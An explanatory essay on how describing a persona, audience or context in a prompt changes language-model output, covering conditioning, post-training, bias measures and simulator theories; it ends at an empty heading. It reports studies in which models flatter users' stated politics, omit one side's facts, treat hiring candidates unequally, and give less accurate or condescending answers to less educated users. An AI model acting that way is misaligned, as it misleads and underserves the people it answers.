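# Describing an Audience, Context or Persona in a Prompt: What It Changes in a Language Model's Output, and Its Limits

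## How the text of a prompt shapes what a model writes

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The prompt is the text that a person or company gives it to start from. Most prompts contain a request, and many also describe a persona, an audience or a context, such as a nurse, a ten-year-old reader or a court filing. Some people add these descriptions to get a more suitable answer. Social scientists use them to have a model fill in opinion surveys in place of real respondents. Others hope that the right description will offset the prejudices or one-sided outlook that a model acquired from its training.

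Whether descriptions achieve any of this depends partly on how a model turns a prompt into text.

### Predicting the next word

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any run of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, write this as a conditional probability distribution:

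p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here xₙ is the next token and the bar means "given". In their example, "home" is a likely continuation of "Can you come" and "bananas" is an unlikely one. Replacing "come" with "eat" makes "bananas" likely and "home" unlikely.

The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply y₁, y₂, y₃ … to a prompt c is therefore a product:

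p(y₁ | c) × p(y₂ | c, y₁) × p(y₃ | c, y₁, y₂) × …

The probability of each token in a reply depends on the prompt, so a description at the top can affect the last sentence as well as the first. Conditioning means supplying text that makes some outputs more probable and others less. It does not change the model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training.

Changing one expression can affect a model's answer in ordinary use too. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models pairs of political questions that differed only in a contested term, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". The questions described neither a speaker nor a reader. Changing the term reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) and in 4.2% for three closed ones. The paired terms are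 not exact synonyms, so some of these reversals may reflect a real difference in meaning.

### Base models and post-trained models

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers build a modern assistant in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to continue documents such as books, news articles, code and forum threads. The resulting base model has learned only to predict text. Given the line "Explain the proposed rent cap", it might well continue with a second exam question, because exam papers contain lines like that. To get an answer, a user has to make an answer the likely continuation, for instance by formatting the prompt as a conversation with a helpful assistant. One early prompt of this kind put fourteen sample conversations before the request.

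Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers supply dialogues and adjust the parameters so that the replies come closer to what they want. The model writes these replies as the Assistant, the character it takes on by default after post-training, but it still works by predicting continuations. Reinforcement learning, a common post-training method, rewards good replies and penalises drift away from the base model, so *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes it as redistributing probability within the pre-trained distribution.

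A prompt for a base model has to establish a speaker, while a post-trained model already has one that any description in the prompt has to work against. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models predicted human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison, across model families and sizes. Results from one kind of model may therefore not carry over to the other.

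### Speaker, reader and situation

Take the request "Explain the city's proposed rent cap" and rewrite it three times, changing one thing each time:

- "You are a landlord with two flats. Explain the city's proposed rent cap."
- "Explain the city's proposed rent cap to a landlord with two flats."
- "Explain the city's proposed rent cap. The text will appear on the ballot paper for next month's referendum."

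The landlord who speaks is a persona: the speaker whom the prompt asks the model to write as. One would expect the first person to become more probable, along with complaints about repair bills. The landlord who reads is an audience. That version should turn towards what the rules would require of an owner, and nothing in it settles whether the writer likes the cap. The ballot paper supplies a context, meaning the situation described in the prompt, such as the institution, the purpose and the stakes. It favours short, neutral sentences. (Engineers often use "context" for all the text a model receives, which is a much broader sense.)

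Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, distinguished the speaker from the reader with two templates, "You are a lawyer" and "You are talking to a fireman". In a survey, *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that researchers use "persona" both for a role given to the model and for a profile of its user. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses the word in the second sense, for an audience of hotel guests, one on a company's budget and one a travelling student, to whom the model makes a recommendation. A few words can decide whether a prompt describes the reader, as in "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", or the speaker, as in "Answer as a conservative Republican".

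In practice the categories overlap. The ballot-paper prompt names no one, yet it implies readers (voters) and a speaker (an election office). Even a bare question implies a sender. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked models to describe the likely sender of a plain survey question, and in 94% of 353 replies the models named a researcher, pollster or academic. They acknowledge that such replies may not reflect the computation that produces a model's answers, but it would still be a mistake to treat a prompt that names no audience as a neutral baseline.

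The distinction between persona and audience is still useful because the two have measurably different effects. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave five models a political persona and, separately, information about the user's identity and opinions, then scored the replies on a left-to-right political scale. The choice of persona accounted for roughly 11% to 25% of the variation in the replies' positions on that scale, while assigning a persona accounted for at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's information shifted them. So a persona mostly sets the starting position, and information about the user shifts the replies from there. The evidence comes from five models and American politics, and the size of the effects may well differ elsewhere.

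### Three forms of inherited bias

Inherited bias is bias that a model acquired at either stage of training. It takes three forms, each affecting a different part of the model's behaviour.

When a prompt does not specify whose view to give, a model may write from a skewed default viewpoint. Törnberg and Schimmel put 1,540 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to six models under a plain prompt. Every model answered more like Democrats than like Republicans on a majority of the questions (57% to 63%). Törnberg and Schimmel's central argument is that the plain prompt suggests an academic is asking and the models adjust their answers to suit that person, which may explain part of the lean.

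When a prompt asks a model to portray a member of a group, the model may give a distorted picture of that group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, asked GPT-4 for the views on immigration of a person with impaired vision. The reply focused on being unable to see images of crowds at the border. They also collected answers from people in each group they studied and from outsiders imitating them. For the persona with impaired vision, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' in most comparisons. The models date from 2023, so these results don't show how common the problem is today.

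A model can treat people unequally depending on how a prompt describes them. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had 29 models make hiring decisions across 177 occupations. The post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones.

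*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more common taxonomy of representational bias, allocational bias and differences in quality of service. A distorted picture is a representational bias, and unequal treatment covers the other two categories. A skewed default viewpoint fits none of the three neatly. The paper also calls allocational bias a direct consequence of representational bias. If that were strictly true, correcting a model's picture of a group would also correct its decisions about the group's members, but there is not much reason to expect this.

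One reason is that an instruction in a prompt conditions only the conversation it appears in. Asking for both sides of the rent-cap debate changes the probabilities of replies to that request, but not how the model portrays a blind person or chooses between two applicants for a flat in another conversation. Training alters the model's parameters, so it affects behavior across conversations, but unevenly. In ten matched pairs of base and post-trained models, the hiring study found that post-training increased the advantages of women and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates, which a check on gender alone would have missed.

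Tests that target the same form of bias can disagree. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, measured the share of a model's answers that matched a stereotype, where 0.5 indicates no lean. GPT-5.4-mini scored 1.00 when choosing between groups in a decision and 0.57 when completing sentences about the same groups. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared standard tests of gender and occupation with more realistic tasks, such as bedtime stories, user profiles and language exercises, and found no correspondence between the two across seven models. Techniques aimed at one bias can also lower scores on others. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), techniques aimed at racial bias lowered a combined score for stereotyping and language quality by an average of 1.70 points on race and 3.20 points on professions.

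### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Much of the research on simulated opinion compares distributions of answers, that is, the share of people (or of repeated model outputs) that falls on each option. A standard measure is total variation distance:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares choosing option i in the two distributions. The formula adds up the absolute differences between them and halves the sum, because a surplus on one option is a shortfall on another and would otherwise be counted twice. The result is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common.

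In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) instructed GPT-4o, a post-trained model, to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and ran the prompt 200 times. The model answered A every time. The distance between the requested and observed distributions is ½ × (|0.70 − 1.00| + |0.30 − 0.00|) = 0.30. When they asked the model to describe the distribution in a single reply, it gave 0.70 and 0.30, a distance of 0.

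The distance between a model's answers and people's answers is hard to interpret without a baseline. One useful baseline is how much people differ from each other. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports a distance of 0.49 between the labels that a group of models and a group of people gave to the same material, close to the 0.45 between two groups of the human labellers. Another useful baseline is a blind guess that spreads the answers evenly over the options. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) used 59 survey questions about the economy, each with four options. The blind guess had an average distance of 0.271 from the real answers, while the post-trained model Qwen3-14B, answering as individual respondents, did worse, at 0.458.

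Total variation also ignores the order of the options, so changing "strongly agree" to "agree" counts as much as changing it to "strongly disagree". For this reason, Grief-Albert and colleagues also report Wasserstein distance, which measures how far along the scale the answers have to move. Total variation also ignores who gave which answer. If half of a city's landlords support a cap and half oppose it, a simulation that gets every landlord wrong still scores a perfect 0. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that, in real data, such changes can worsen the fit to the overall distribution.

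### Change, resemblance and bias

Three questions about a description are easy to confuse: whether it changes the output, whether the output then matches real people, and whether the output is less biased.

A persona can change a model's answers substantially while making them less representative of the people it describes. Suppose that 70% of a city's landlords oppose a rent cap and 30% support it. Without a persona, a model opposes the cap in 60% of its repeated answers. With a landlord persona, it opposes the cap every time. The persona has raised opposition by 40 percentage points, but the gap between the model and real landlords has grown from 10 points to 30. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) studied prompts that describe a person's demographic background and distinguished between changing the output and improving it. Such prompts changed the outputs of seven post-trained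 models and could improve performance, but the paper urged care in sensitive applications.

Judging whether a model is biased requires a standard for how it ought to behave, which no distance between distributions supplies. Resemblance to people cannot be that standard, because people are biased. In the field experiments with human employers that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, disabled applicants received 41% fewer positive responses than equally qualified applicants without a disability. The models' penalty was about 6%. A prompt that made a model reproduce those employers' behavior would therefore make it treat disabled applicants far worse than it does by default. The default is also unfair, because equally qualified candidates still face different odds depending on whether they have a disability.

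## What changes when the prompt names the reader

Writers adjust a text to the people they expect to read it, and a model's training data contains many examples of this. Fanton, Falenska and Roth (2023), in *How-to Guides for Specific Audiences*, collected 2,112 articles from wikiHow, a collaboratively edited site of instructions. Each article's title names women, men, children or teenagers as the readers. The median article has 352 words for children and 544 for teenagers. Some guides exist in two versions, such as the guide to flirting, which gives children one step on eye contact and teenagers more than ten.

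A model trained to predict such text will tend to learn these patterns, because short articles and simple steps are more probable after a title with "for Kids" in it. Naming a reader in a prompt can then draw on the same association. Fanton and colleagues studied the articles, not a model, so this is an inference from how pre-training works, though a fairly safe one.

The same articles also contain their writers' assumptions about the readers. The version of "Act Like a Kid Again" for girls recommends plenty of fruit and vegetables and not too much sugar, while the version for boys recommends every snack they loved as a child. Among the titles that begin with "Be", those for women most often continue with "popular" or "cute", and those for men with "cool" or "more" (as in "more physically attractive"). Training a model to predict text does not separate the useful adjustments from the stereotypes,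 because both are regularities in the text.

### Style, selection and substance

Naming an audience can change a text's style, what it includes, or its substance (what it asserts or advises). wikiHow's guide to clear skin tells women "Don't rub your face!" and tells men to dry theirs, "but not roughly", which is mostly a difference of style.

*Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* (Liu, Li and Briskin, 2026) gives a good example of selection. A journalist wants to explain a finding that coffee may reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes. The version for the public says that compounds in coffee may improve how the body uses insulin, and explains what this means for coffee drinkers. Clinicians get the size of the effect and its implications for treatment, and researchers get the study method and the biochemistry. These three versions don't contradict each other, but the two versions of "Act Like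 a Kid Again" differ in substance, because one warns against the sugar that the other recommends.

A landlord and a tenant may want different parts of a rent cap explained, but the permitted increase is the same for both. There is no sharp line, however, between choosing which facts to include and changing the substance of an explanation. An explanation for landlords that lists every drawback of the cap and none of its benefits could mislead them even if every sentence is true.

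### Naming an audience, a purpose or both

Guides to prompting have long recommended naming the reader. *Principled Instructions Are All You Need* (Bsharat, Myrzakhan and Shen, 2023) lists this second among its 26 tips.

Qiu, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *Scenarios and Approaches for Situated Natural Language Explanations*, tested how much naming the reader adds. They chose three audiences for each of 100 statements to be explained. For "Educational technology can be meaningful", the audiences were students, teachers and parents. The researchers also noted a "desired feature" for each audience, meaning what that audience wants from the explanation. Teachers, for example, want to save time on teaching tasks. They then wrote a reference explanation for each pairing of statement and audience, and gave seven models prompts that named the audience, the desired feature or both.

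The first measure was the similarity in meaning between a model's explanation and the reference, on a scale from −1 to 1. The second, the matching score, compares the model's explanation with all three references for the same statement:

matching = −ln [ exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃)) ]

Here s₁ is the explanation's similarity to the reference for the intended audience, and s₂ and s₃ are its similarities to the references for the other two. A lower score means the explanation fits its intended audience better than it fits the others.

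| The prompt names | Similarity (higher is better) | Matching (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| The audience | 0.599 | 1.046 |
| The desired feature | 0.602 | 1.040 |
| Both | 0.634 | 1.021 |

Prompts that named both the audience and what it wanted worked best, and naming only the audience was no more useful than stating only what the reader wanted. This makes sense, since "teachers" leaves the model to guess what teachers care about. The test design also partly explains the result, because the people who wrote the references knew the desired feature.

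The differences are small. An explanation equally similar to all three references would score ln 3, or about 1.099, and even the best prompts did not score far below that. But the formula compresses the scale, so an explanation with a similarity of 0.8 to the right reference and 0.5 to each of the others would still score 0.91.

A larger problem is that no student, teacher or parent read the explanations. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro scored worse than the older GPT-3.5, apparently because they wrote detailed lists of up to seven points while the references were short, though some readers may have preferred the lists. When Qiu and colleagues put the finished explanations for the other two audiences into the prompt, similarity rose to 0.766, against an average of 0.625 for all prompts, but matching hardly changed (1.031 against 1.042). The models had copied the form of the references, but their explanations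 did not fit the reader much better.

### Whether readers are better served

In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer "why" questions for readers whose education ended at elementary school, high school or graduate school. Raters who did not know the intended level guessed it correctly about 50% of the time across 400 questions, compared with 33% expected by chance. They took most of the explanations to be for high-school readers. For a set of 40 questions, the researchers also picked explanations from the web for each level, and raters matched 79% of these to the correct level.

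Raters judged some of GPT-4's answers for high-school and graduate readers to be elementary. This happened more often with questions resembling those on "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model may have associated these questions with simple answers so strongly that this outweighed the reader named in the prompt.

In a second experiment, adults with each level of education judged whether the explanations were informative to them. An explanation counted as informative if it introduced a concept the person didn't know and connected it to something they did. The web texts were informative about 20% more often than GPT-4's explanations, in relative terms. Physics graduates found an informative GPT-4 explanation at their own level for only 19% of the questions, even though the experiment used only explanations that raters had placed at the right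 level. The comparison somewhat favours the web texts, because the researchers took the graduate texts from journals and the elementary ones from the Reddit forum, and those sources are easy to tell apart. The researchers also used an old version of GPT-4.

*Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (Panigrahi and August, 2026) tested newer models with a different task. Each model wrote five versions of an answer to each of 98 scientific questions, for a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher. The versions were supposed to become steadily more complex, and Panigrahi and August measured their jargon (the share of words outside a list of 3,000 familiar ones), information (the number of separate facts) and length.

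Length rose at all four steps for 77% to 100% of the questions, depending on the model. Jargon did so for 46% of the questions with the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its "thinking" mode, and for 5% with GPT-5.1. The best result for all three measures together was 17%. The test is strict, since five texts in random order would pass it on any one measure only once in 120 times. GPT-5.1 used more jargon for the junior PhD student than for the college student 95% of the time, but more for the senior researcher than for the postdoctoral researcher only 28% of the time. A senior researcher may not need more jargon than a postdoc, so the labels may explain some of the failures. With labels running from "child" to "expert", the best model's figure for jargon rose to 80%, though GPT-5.1 reached only 18%.

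So the models reliably write more for a more expert reader. But length is a poor measure of complexity, because a simple explanation often needs extra sentences to explain its terms.

The same paper reports a small user study in which sixteen people, mostly with scientific backgrounds, explored unfamiliar topics with an ordinary chatbot and with one that had a slider for five levels of complexity. Thirteen liked the slider's flexibility, and ten wanted the levels to be more distinct. With the ordinary chatbot, seven typed out the level they wanted. The study recorded preferences, not learning, but it suggests that readers gain more from being able to adjust a text than from a model's first guess at what they need based on a label.

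### Six cues to who is asking

Most people who consult a chatbot don't describe themselves, but the model may still have their name, a saved profile or their earlier messages. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six cues to a user's age, gender or race:

- a name, either in the user's message or in the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation)
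- an explicit statement such as "I am a woman", in either of the same two places
- an earlier conversation, either a real one or one that a language model had made up

Seven models gave more than ten million answers to 1,666 questions from four tasks. The tasks were giving advice on health, law, benefits, politics and pay, judging whether medical claims were true, deciding who was at fault in personal disputes, and writing texts about political issues.

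Weeber and colleagues tested for differences between groups in 24 combinations of a task and a trait, counting each advice topic separately. They found a statistically significant difference in 1 combination when the system prompt included a name, in 20 when the user stated the trait explicitly, and in 9 when the model was given a real earlier conversation. A researcher who tested only names would therefore conclude that the models were almost free of bias, while one who tested only explicit statements would find bias nearly everywhere. The direction of the difference can also change. In the disputes and the political writing, earlier conversations often led to higher scores for Black users and lower ones for white users, and explicit statements did the opposite.

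Despite this, answers under different cues correlated very strongly (0.91 to 0.96). The two results are compatible because the correlation is calculated across all the questions, and most of the variation in the answers comes from the questions themselves. The cues produce different gaps between groups, but those gaps are only a small part of the variation.

One reason for the disagreement is that the cues carry different information. People rarely state their race before asking about a lease, so a model may treat the statement as a request to take race into account. A name is weaker evidence of a trait, and an earlier conversation contains much that is unrelated to the user's traits. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) adds dialect to the comparison by translating prompts into African American Vernacular English. Dialect and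 explicit statements had stronger effects than names or earlier conversations.

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) examined which features of an earlier conversation change a model's answers. They appended questions about pay, health, law, benefits and politics to thousands of real conversations. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between sociodemographic groups, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. But individual conversations could change the recommendation by as much as $20,000. The best predictor was the topic of the conversation, such as job hunting or travel. Groups differ somewhat in what they talk about, which explains part of the gap between them.

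The models also seem bad at working out who the user is. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, to infer seven traits from a conversation. For only two of them, gender and English proficiency, did it do better than always naming the most common group. In ordinary use, then, the more serious problem may be that advice varies arbitrarily. Someone who happened to plan a holiday before asking about pay could get noticeably different advice, whatever group they belong to.

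### Agreeing with a presumed reader

Explicit statements of political identity have much larger effects. Törnberg and Schimmel asked six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. Under the plain prompt, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to between 14% and 43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85% and 93%. Introducing the asker as a university researcher who audits AI made little difference.

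They also asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear. The models chose the Democratic-leaning option 75% of the time under the plain prompt, 87% when the person was a progressive and 19% when the person was a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel compare this to audience design, in which speakers fit what they say to their listeners.

The experiment shows convincingly that the models adjust to a stated identity, but it is less clear how much of their default lean comes from guessing that the reader is liberal. A model that leaned left for other reasons would also have more room to move right than left, so it would produce much the same pattern.

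Fu and colleagues tested separately how models adjust to a user's identity and to a user's opinion. Thirteen models commented on balanced news items. In one condition the prompt included a short profile of a political type, such as "Committed Conservatives", and in another it included a first-person opinion with no profile. All 13 models moved towards the side the profile suggested, although the user had expressed no view. The models that moved most in response to a profile tended to move least in response to an opinion (a rank correlation of −0.76), so a test that used only opinions would have missed some of the worst cases.

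Some models give more weight to a user's profile than to the opinion the user states. When a user with the "Committed Conservatives" profile argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi K2.5 moved 6.9 points to the right on a scale from −10 to +10.

Readers may find this kind of tailoring hard to spot. According to a panel of three judging models, the share of replies that left out one side's facts rose from 9% to 28% when the prompt included the user's opinion, but only to 20% when it included a profile of the user. But the prompt also told the responding models to write for this user and not to mention the user's background, so the experiment itself encouraged some concealment.

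Saved information can have a similar effect. In a small study, *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), political statements in ChatGPT's custom instructions or memory changed its answers to eight questions on other topics. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) uses the term "perspective sycophancy" for excessive mirroring of a user's viewpoint, a definition that doesn't specify how much mirroring is excessive.

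### Worse answers for some readers

A model can also give some readers less accurate or less useful answers. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) reports an experiment that put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B were all less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Claude Opus declined to answer almost 11% of the questions for less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% without a biography. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of those Claude gave to less educated users. In one, Claude called a question "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

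These models are now old, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies they generated were caricatures and that people seldom introduce themselves this way.

More recently, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, started with real writing requests that Chinese speakers had sent to chatbots. A model translated each request into English several times, with different levels of skill in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). Then 34 open-weight models answered a sample of 5,000 of these translations. A one-point improvement in one of these skills, on a four-point scale, went with answers that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale, depending on the skill. A tenfold increase in model size went with an improvement of about 0.21 points. Misspellings in the request did not reappear in the answers, but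 weak organisation and limited vocabulary tended to. People who ask for help with a letter because their English is limited may therefore get a weaker letter.

The two studies probably measure different things. Poole-Dayan and colleagues kept the questions the same, so the loss of accuracy must come from the description of the reader. Zhou and colleagues changed the request itself, and the ideas in a request that scores low on content are less developed, so the model has less information to use. Human raters gave the translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning, so some of it was lost. Leaving out the biography would solve the first problem, but the second needs a different solution, such as a model that checks what the user meant before it writes.

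### When tailoring becomes stereotyping

A model should sometimes give different people different answers. Weeber and colleagues point out that extreme tiredness and nausea may not be an emergency for most men but are symptoms of a heart attack for many women. Suppose a woman of 60 says she has both and asks whether she can wait until morning. A model that urges her to get help at once, and explains why, is using her sex as medical evidence, which serves her better than advice suited to the average man.

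Suppose she has not mentioned her sex, and the model has only an ambiguous name and an earlier conversation about football to go on. If it assumes she is a man and suggests a good night's sleep, the mistake could kill her. Even correctly guessing that a user is a man would not justify much reassurance, since what holds for most men does not hold for all. It would be better for the model to ask the user's sex, or to tell any reader that these symptoms can mean a heart attack, particularly in women.

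Changing the substance of an answer seems legitimate when the reader's trait is relevant to what is true or advisable and the reader can see that the model has relied on it. It becomes stereotyping when the model relies on an assumption about the group instead of something the reader has said or could easily be asked. The reply that shifted to the political right for a conservative with a left-leaning opinion is a clear example.

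Other cases are harder to judge by appearance. In the study by Weeber and colleagues, models advised older users to seek medical attention over 10 percentage points more often when the prompt stated their age. Doctors had checked the questions to make sure that the right answer did not depend on who was asking, even though extra caution for older users sounds sensible.

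## Whether a model has one voice or many

A model can fit an answer to its reader, but the answer still comes in somebody's voice. If a chatbot gives an opinion on a rent cap, there are three common accounts of where that opinion comes from:

- Averaging: the model states the average opinion of its training text.
- Many speakers: the model can continue a text as many different people would, and the prompt makes some of them more probable than others.
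- Default character: post-training has made one character, the Assistant, the speaker unless the prompt calls for another.

These accounts predict different results when someone asks a model the same question many times. Suppose half the writers in the training text would rate a rent cap 2 out of 10 and the other half would rate it 8.

| If this account is right | Repeating a plain question gives | Describing a speaker gives |
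|---|---|---|
| Averaging | About 5 every time | Little change |
| Many speakers | A mixture of 2s and 8s | Different proportions of 2s and 8s |
| Default character | Nearly the same score every time, which need not be 5 | A new score, for as long as the description has an effect |

Researchers can't distinguish many speakers from one erratic speaker if they have only one score per sample. They need several answers in each sample to check whether those answers fit together as one person's would. Two of the accounts can also both be true, since a base model could contain many speakers while its post-trained version defaults to one of them.

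### The hidden speaker

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, express the many-speakers account as a formula. They treat the speaker, including that person's beliefs, emotions and goals, as a hidden variable z. Their version is an integral, but with a finite list of speakers it becomes a sum:

p(text | prompt) = Σ_z p(text | z, prompt) × p(z | prompt)

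The last term is the probability that speaker z is writing, given the prompt. The term before it is the probability that this speaker would continue with this text. One could generate text by picking a speaker at random according to p(z | prompt) and then writing as that speaker would. A model does not literally do this, but its outputs could follow the same distribution.

A prompt changes each speaker's probability by Bayes' rule. The new probability is the speaker's prior probability times the chance that this speaker would have written the prompt, rescaled so that all the speakers' probabilities add up to 1. An invented example has three types of writer and a prompt that opens with a remark about moving the ewes before lambing.

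| Writer | Prior | Chance of writing the remark | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.14 |
| Student | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.14 |
| Farmer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.71 |

The products add up to 0.042, and dividing each by that total gives the posteriors. The farmer has gone from the least likely writer to the most likely, although the prompt never mentions a farmer.

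Suppose the text goes on to discuss a limit on taking river water for irrigation, which 20% of the office workers, 40% of the students and 90% of the farmers oppose. The text would oppose the limit 33% of the time without the remark and 73% of the time with it. The remark has nothing to do with rivers and doesn't change any writer's opinion, but it makes the writer more likely to be a farmer.

One can split any probability distribution into parts like this, so the formula is not evidence that a model works this way. The formula can even describe a model with a single default character, if p(z | prompt) stays close to 1 for the same speaker whatever the prompt. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training does roughly that, by making the personality part of z largely independent of the prompt. The many-speakers account needs evidence that models infer something about the speaker and that this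 inference affects what they write.

### The case for many speakers

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that the people who wrote a model's training text contradict each other, but most individual documents are fairly consistent because each had an author with a particular set of beliefs. Someone who argues that rutabagas are sentient probably holds other unusual beliefs, and a model that uses this connection will predict the rest of the document better. Training for prediction therefore favours models that infer who is writing.

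Andreas tested this in a toy world. A program generated 10,000 short articles, each a list of ten statements by one of three types of author. Type A believes one set of statements, type B believes a different set, and type O believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the articles, without labeling their authors.

Of the articles the network then produced, 31% fitted a type A author, 33% a type B author and 36% only a type O author. This is close to the equal thirds in the training data, whereas a network that averaged its authors would have mixed the two sets of beliefs far more often. A simple classifier could also identify the author's type from the network's internal state partway through an article, with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for type A articles, the network wrote type A statements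 89% of the time. This last result is the most important because it shows that the state influences the text rather than just correlating with it.

Product reviews are a real example of this world, because reviewers disagree with one another but each usually has one attitude to the product. Andreas describes an earlier experiment in which a network learned to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, and its value predicted whether the rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the generated reviews favourable or hostile.

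Models of ordinary text are less consistent about who is speaking. Andreas quotes a passage from a version of GPT-3 in which the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, and also that she always made it for them when they were a child. These claims contradict each other, so the model had not kept track of a coherent speaker even for three sentences. Current models rarely make mistakes this crude, but the example shows that models can be better or worse at inferring a speaker.

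A further premise is that the model doesn't settle on a speaker in advance. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot is asked to think of an object and answers yes-or-no questions until the player gives up and asks what it was. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. This could not happen if it had chosen an object at the start.

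Shanahan and colleagues view characters the same way. At any point in a conversation, many characters fit the text so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out. They call the model a simulator and the characters simulacra. They also point out that a chatbot could record its object in notes hidden from the player. Many current models write hidden reasoning before they answer, so they may well pass this test, but the object they write down would still be one of many they could have picked.

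Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a base model has no beliefs or goals, and no authentic voice behind the characters. The game doesn't establish this, since a human improviser can also make up answers on the spot while having opinions. A better argument is that pre-training adjusts the model only to predict the next token accurately, and the training text contains people with opposite aims, so there is no obvious reason for the model to adopt any one person's aims. This argument doesn't apply to a post-trained model, because post-training favours some kinds of reply over others. Shanahan and colleagues say they focus on the base model.

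Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, tested a post-trained model, GPT-3.5. They gave it standard psychological questionnaires after material unrelated to values, such as a conversation about grammar or an encyclopedia paragraph about jazz. They also tried formatting the questions as computer code. Changing the conversation topic or the layout produced statistically significant shifts in the scores on all ten personal values and all six cultural values. For example, the model scored higher on indulgence after a conversation about jokes than after one about grammar.

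Kovač and colleagues describe a language model as a "superposition of perspectives" rather than an individual, because people's values are fairly stable over their lives while a model's change with context. They use "perspective" more broadly than "character", since a log file or a piece of code also has one. Their experiment is good evidence that one questionnaire can't reveal "the" values of a model. It is weaker evidence that a model contains many speakers, because one very suggestible speaker would produce similar results.

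They also asked 16 models to answer as a person with particular values. They measured success as the average score on the requested values minus the average score on the others, with all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A model that ignored the instruction would get about 0. On personal values, GPT-3.5 scored 0.68 and LLaMA-65B, a base model, scored 0.09. These models differ in more than their post-training, but the result suggests that post-training makes it easier to change the speaker by instruction. Post-training can do this while also creating a default character, because playing a part on request is one of the things a helpful assistant does.

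The many-speakers account matters for research as well as theory. Simulated surveys, such as those by Argyle and colleagues, rely on the assumption that a model contains many distributions of opinion, one for each kind of respondent.

In *Don't think of LLMs as entities but as simulators*, a post from December 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy advised people to ask a model which group of people would be good at exploring a topic and what they would say, rather than what "you" think about it. He reasoned that the model has not thought about the topic over time and formed an opinion, as a person might have. If the prompt insists on "you", the model simulates a personality implied by its fine-tuning data (the examples used in post-training).

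So Karpathy accepts that there is a default character and doubts only that its opinion deserves special weight. A later post by Karpathy (2026) gives a reason for the doubt. Karpathy spent four hours improving an argument with a model's help and found the result convincing, but then the model argued the opposite and was just as convincing.

### One character as the default

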